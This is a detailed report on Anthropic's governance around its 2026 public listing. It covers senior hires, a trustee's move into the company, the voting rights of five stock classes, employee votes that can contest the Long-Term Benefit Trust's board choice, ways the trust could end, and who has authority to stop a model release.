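Anthropic hired much of its senior business team while the trust was still filling its seats. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, became chief product officer in May 2024. He led product engineering, product management and design as the company expanded its business applications and tried to bring Claude to more people. In January 2026 he moved to Labs, Anthropic's group for experimental products, and Ami Vora took over the product organization.

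Krishna Rao also joined in May 2024, as chief financial officer, from the sports merchandise company Fanatics Commerce. In 2025 Anthropic hired Paul Smith from the software company ServiceNow as chief commercial officer, to expand its sales to businesses. That October, Rahul Patil joined as chief technology officer from the payments company Stripe, to lead computing infrastructure and other engineering.

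When Anthropic hired Krieger and Rao, the trust had no publicly known appointee on the board. The company announced the first, Kreps, shortly afterward. By the time Smith and Patil joined, the trust had two appointees on the board, Kreps and Hastings. Anthropic hired all four executives to build, sell or finance products, the kind of ordinary business in which it never expected the trust to intervene.

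OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later under pressure from investors and staff. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He said this was partly because directors elected by the trust still owe legal duties to stockholders. TIME concluded that these directors would face similar incentives to the rest of the board, which would limit the trust's influence.

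That conclusion is probably slightly too strong. Israel himself told TIME that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives the board flexibility. A board majority could dismiss a chief executive it judged reckless and defend the decision as good for the company. But it would have to expect the same resistance OpenAI's directors met from investors and employees.

### Cuéllar's move into the company

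In August 2026, Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He leads its work on policy, international engagement and relations with governments. When he joined the trust in January, he was planning to return to Stanford University that summer and run two of its programs.

Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the trust to join the company and that the trust would choose a successor "under its normal process". It did not say what the move meant for the trust's independence, when he and the company began discussing the job, or whether he had stayed out of any trust decisions after that.

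The timing of the job offer matters because of what happened while Cuéllar was a trustee. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board and Bernanke as a trustee, and Anthropic gave trustees their new role in reviewing risk reports. If the job first came up in late July, it could have affected little of his work as a trustee. If it came up in the spring, he may have helped choose a director of his future employer while he was considering the offer. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he acted improperly, but outsiders cannot tell when the job first came up.

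The trust's rules against financial interests cover what trustees own while they serve. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a different kind of interest, which may be large because senior executives at technology companies usually receive much of their pay in stock. A trustee who has seen a colleague make this move and wants to follow him would have a reason to avoid offending management, even if nobody at Anthropic ever mentioned a job.

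Many public bodies require a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for the organizations they oversaw. Cuéllar went straight from the trust to Anthropic, so either the trust has no such rule or someone waived it. The trust agreement might show which, but it is unpublished.

The move can reasonably be defended. Cuéllar gave up his vote when he took the job, and he had spent most of his career in public institutions. An executive who has served as a trustee may take the trust's concerns more seriously than one who has not. Morley and colleagues, the trust's lawyers, also never promised complete separation from the company. They wrote that the trust's internal governance was designed to combine "a degree of independence" with a close working relationship. Only one of the five departures led to a job at the company, which is too few to show a pattern.

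Still, the earlier departures suggest a stricter standard. Matheny left because his main job might someday create a conflict of interest, and Christiano resigned before starting work for the government. Cuéllar also resigned before changing jobs, but his new employer was the company he had been overseeing, so the doubt is about his last months as a trustee. The trust could reduce that doubt for future trustees by adopting and publishing a cooling-off period.

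The move also left the trust with three members during Anthropic's preparations for its stock-market listing, including the September rewrite of its certificate of incorporation. Stubbs filled one of the two vacancies on October 21, five days before the company filed its registration statement, but Cuéllar's seat was still empty.

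## How the 2026 stock-market listing divided control

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders gained control of the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The trust still fills the other four, but a board committee can now contest its choice for one of them.

Anthropic began the listing process on June 1 by confidentially submitting a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the U.S. markets regulator (Anthropic 2026). In August, Weinberg and Pau reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes, partly to insulate them from outside stockholders. Anthropic published the registration statement on October 26. On November 18 it set the price at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 it had estimated the day before (Anthropic 2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, and the sale closed the next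 day. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling non-voting stock privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic 2026).

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. In the table, the "general vote" covers matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Economic rights are a stockholder's claim on the company's profits and value.

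| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Main holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Public investors and the co-founders |
| N | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Amazon, Google and other business partners |
| F | 50.1% of the general vote (one share) | None | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders |
| T | Elects and removes four of seven directors (one share) | None | The trust |
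| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |

The venture investors lost the most from this arrangement. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director. Drawing on the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not. The investors therefore no longer have their own seat, although Razavi, who held it, was still a director when Anthropic filed. Zinner also dates the trust's right to a fourth seat to February 2026, when Liddell joined the board.

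Amazon and Google have large stakes but no general vote. After the offering and the private sale, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Those stakes would shrink slightly if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Stock that Amazon or Google sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally becomes Class A and gains a vote. Class A stock has 49.9% of the general vote however many shares there are, so the new votes would reduce the voting power of other Class A holders but not that of the founders. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company.

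Some of these partners have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner found that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, but cautioned that this does not show any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Still, a revenue target gives management a reason to release products quickly, and neither the trust nor the founders can remove the target by voting.

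### The founders' share

The founders needed a special share because they own little of the company. In *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, The Next Web put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder-CEO taking a company public. Each founder owned 240 million shares in October, which is an even smaller stake.

The founders' Class F share carries a fixed 50.1% of the vote, so issuing new stock cannot dilute it. It would have about 10.04 billion votes if there were 10 billion Class A shares, and about 12.05 billion if Anthropic issued 2 billion more. A motion would fail if the Class F share were voted against it, even if every Class A share were voted for it. Anthropic warned buyers in its registration statement that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

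The founders' lead is larger in practice because they also own more than a tenth of the Class A stock. Rijo adds that Dario Amodei can vote the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which the charities cannot withdraw.

A majority of the founders decides how the Class F share votes, so four of the seven could control the general vote while owning a little over 5% of the company. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the public's votes could decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of Class A votes supported a candidate for director, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the candidate would win. Deadlocks will probably be rare, since seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority unless somebody abstains. They become more likely if departures leave six or four founders.

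The share lapses after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that summarized a TechCrunch report, the founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing. Because they can decline, this does not limit how long their control lasts. If the same majority rule applied after four founders had left, two of the remaining three could control the general vote.

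The founders keep this power even if they give away most of their stock. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If all seven did so, they would together own less than 2% of the company and still have the 50.1%. Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say in how the share is voted.

When the Class F share lapses, Class A holders will control the general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic will then divide the board into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Companies once commonly used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers. A buyer of the Class A stock could not win a majority while the trust still elects four directors, so the staggered terms would matter most if the trust had also ended. If the seven seats were then split into groups of two, two and three, with one group up for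 election each year, a buyer could win at most three seats in the first year and would have to wait until the next election for a majority.

### How employees could overrule the trust

According to ifeng, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without cause (without alleging misconduct), the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. The description of the September certificate in loops mentions no such limit, so the limit was probably added with the listing.

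Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, probably carries that vote. Rijo notes that employees lose it if they join a competitor.

The trust needs the designated seat to have a majority on the seven-member board. If it wants four directors who will replace a reckless chief executive, it can choose only three without the committee's approval. If the committee rejects the fourth candidate and the employees agree with the committee, the trust has three directors and the founders can have three of their own. Under the September certificate, the chief executive could break most ties. If the listed company kept that rule, an empty designated seat would again favor management.

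The limit on removal may matter even more. If a designated director came to side with the founders, the founders would have four of the seven votes. The trust could not replace that director without cause unless the committee or the employees allowed it. The trust would then have lost control of the board despite having elected a majority of its members.

This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. According to ifeng, employees can reject the trust's choice but cannot elect their own candidate, and they have no say over the other three Class T directors. The founders also could not start the process themselves, because the committee would have to object first.

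The nominating committee can challenge the trust, so who sits on it matters. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to fill this committee with independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Trustees must give the committee advance notice when they appoint a new trustee.

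She has only one vote there, and a board normally chooses the members of its own committees. If all four Class T directors acted together, they could presumably change the committee's membership before a dispute reached the employees. With one of the four seats empty, as it was when Anthropic filed, the other three would need support from another director.

A good argument for giving employees this role is that it lets somebody outside the trust contest a bad choice. Employees know how the company behaves, and some joined because of its stated concern for safety. They might well side with the trust, and management would find it hard to reject a director the staff had publicly supported.

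The main argument against letting employees decide a dispute over the designated seat is that they have a lot of money at stake. Class E stock carries no economic rights, but staff at technology companies usually receive part of their pay in stock that does. They might see a director who wanted to delay a profitable model as a threat to their savings. Anthropic chose trustees with no financial stake to avoid this kind of conflict. The ifeng article cites the role OpenAI staff played in Sam Altman's return, and suggests that Anthropic has made that kind of employee power part of its formal structure.

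### How the trust could end

Anthropic's registration statement made the trust agreement public. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among the statement's 33 exhibits, as numbers 99.1 and 99.2. Stein-Perlman had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement more than two years earlier. Outsiders can now check, for instance, whether the trust requires a cooling-off period before a trustee can join the company. Anthropic also filed an investors' rights agreement, the kind of contract that loops had suspected gave Razavi additional powers.

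Under the new arrangements, the trust continues after the founders' control ends. According to ifeng, it could then close if common stockholders ended it with an 85% vote, or if it decided to withdraw and the board approved.

The 85% threshold matches the higher one in the older certificate, but that certificate also allowed a vote by separate groups of stockholders, which founders and investors acting together could win more easily. The ifeng article does not mention this alternative. If it has been removed, the trust is safer than before, and safer still if the 85% applies to all outstanding shares, because many small investors never vote. The founders would also need few allies to block an 85% vote while they hold more than a tenth of the Class A stock, although their gifts to charity will reduce that holding.

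The second route, withdrawal with the board's approval, is harder to judge. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote that the trustees and the board would lose their power to amend it together once the trust could elect a board majority. The right to withdraw gives the same two groups a way to close the trust without a stockholder vote. This would be useful if the trust no longer served a purpose, but it also makes the trust's survival depend on its trustees' resolve. Three trustees make a majority of a full trust, and two were enough in August, when it had three members.

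Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. In its filing, the company said the aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, if the stock passed to a holder who did not share Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is limited because members of the public cannot sue to enforce that purpose.

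All this makes the trust hard for outsiders to remove. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) likewise found that any change to the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties. But the employee vote can take away the trust's working majority without such agreement, because it leaves the trust's rights intact.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic justifies the Class F share on the grounds that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This argument has some basis, because outside stockholders have no obligation to the company's mission, and founders who have promised to give away most of their wealth have less to gain from a high share price than most controlling owners. But the public would have to rely on seven particular people, even though Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought good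 intentions needed better incentives behind them.

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, as Lichtenberg notes. They worry that managers who cannot lose a vote have little reason to listen to stockholders. KSL reports that annual elections, which most major American companies now hold, make boards more responsive to stockholders on executive pay and strategy. At Anthropic, the founders have enough votes to win those elections every year. This partly helps the trust, because investors impatient for profits cannot elect directors to oppose it, although the founders can.

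Companies still use such structures despite the opposition. According to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is evidence against the claim that founder control usually hurts investors, but it may also reflect selection, because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes. Stockholder returns are also weak evidence of whether a company treats the public well, which is what the trust is meant to ensure.

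Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those trustees chose their successors, so the founders' influence may continue after the first trustees have left.

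In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the structure with Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than stockholders. They considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. That would be a harder test than any Anthropic has publicly faced. The Class F share would protect a costly safety decision from angry investors if the founders supported it, but it would also protect the founders if they wanted to go ahead over the trust's objection.

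### Who can stop a model's release?

Anthropic has publicly said that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions.

OpenAI's rules are clearer on paper. Its chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But an agreement with California's attorney general gives the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. This arrangement also has a weakness, because many of the nonprofit's directors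 sit on the board of the business they oversee.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Hastings is the lead independent director. All three probably hold seats that the trust fills, so the trust's appointees have the board's main safety role. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but neither KSL nor Stokel-Walker describes Anthropic's committee as having that power.

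The full board could almost certainly stop a model release, because it oversees the chief executive and can dismiss him. Anthropic needs the trustees' approval only when it argues that a model adds little to existing dangers, and that rule is part of a voluntary policy. For any other release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove three of them without cause and choose replacements, but replacing the designated director could mean an employee vote. The trustees would need to start well before the launch, because a company can release a model in a day.

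Delaying a model has also become more expensive. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and that about $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Directors who wanted to hold back a major model would have to weigh the danger of releasing it against those bills, and the trust's mandate requires trustees to consider the bills too.
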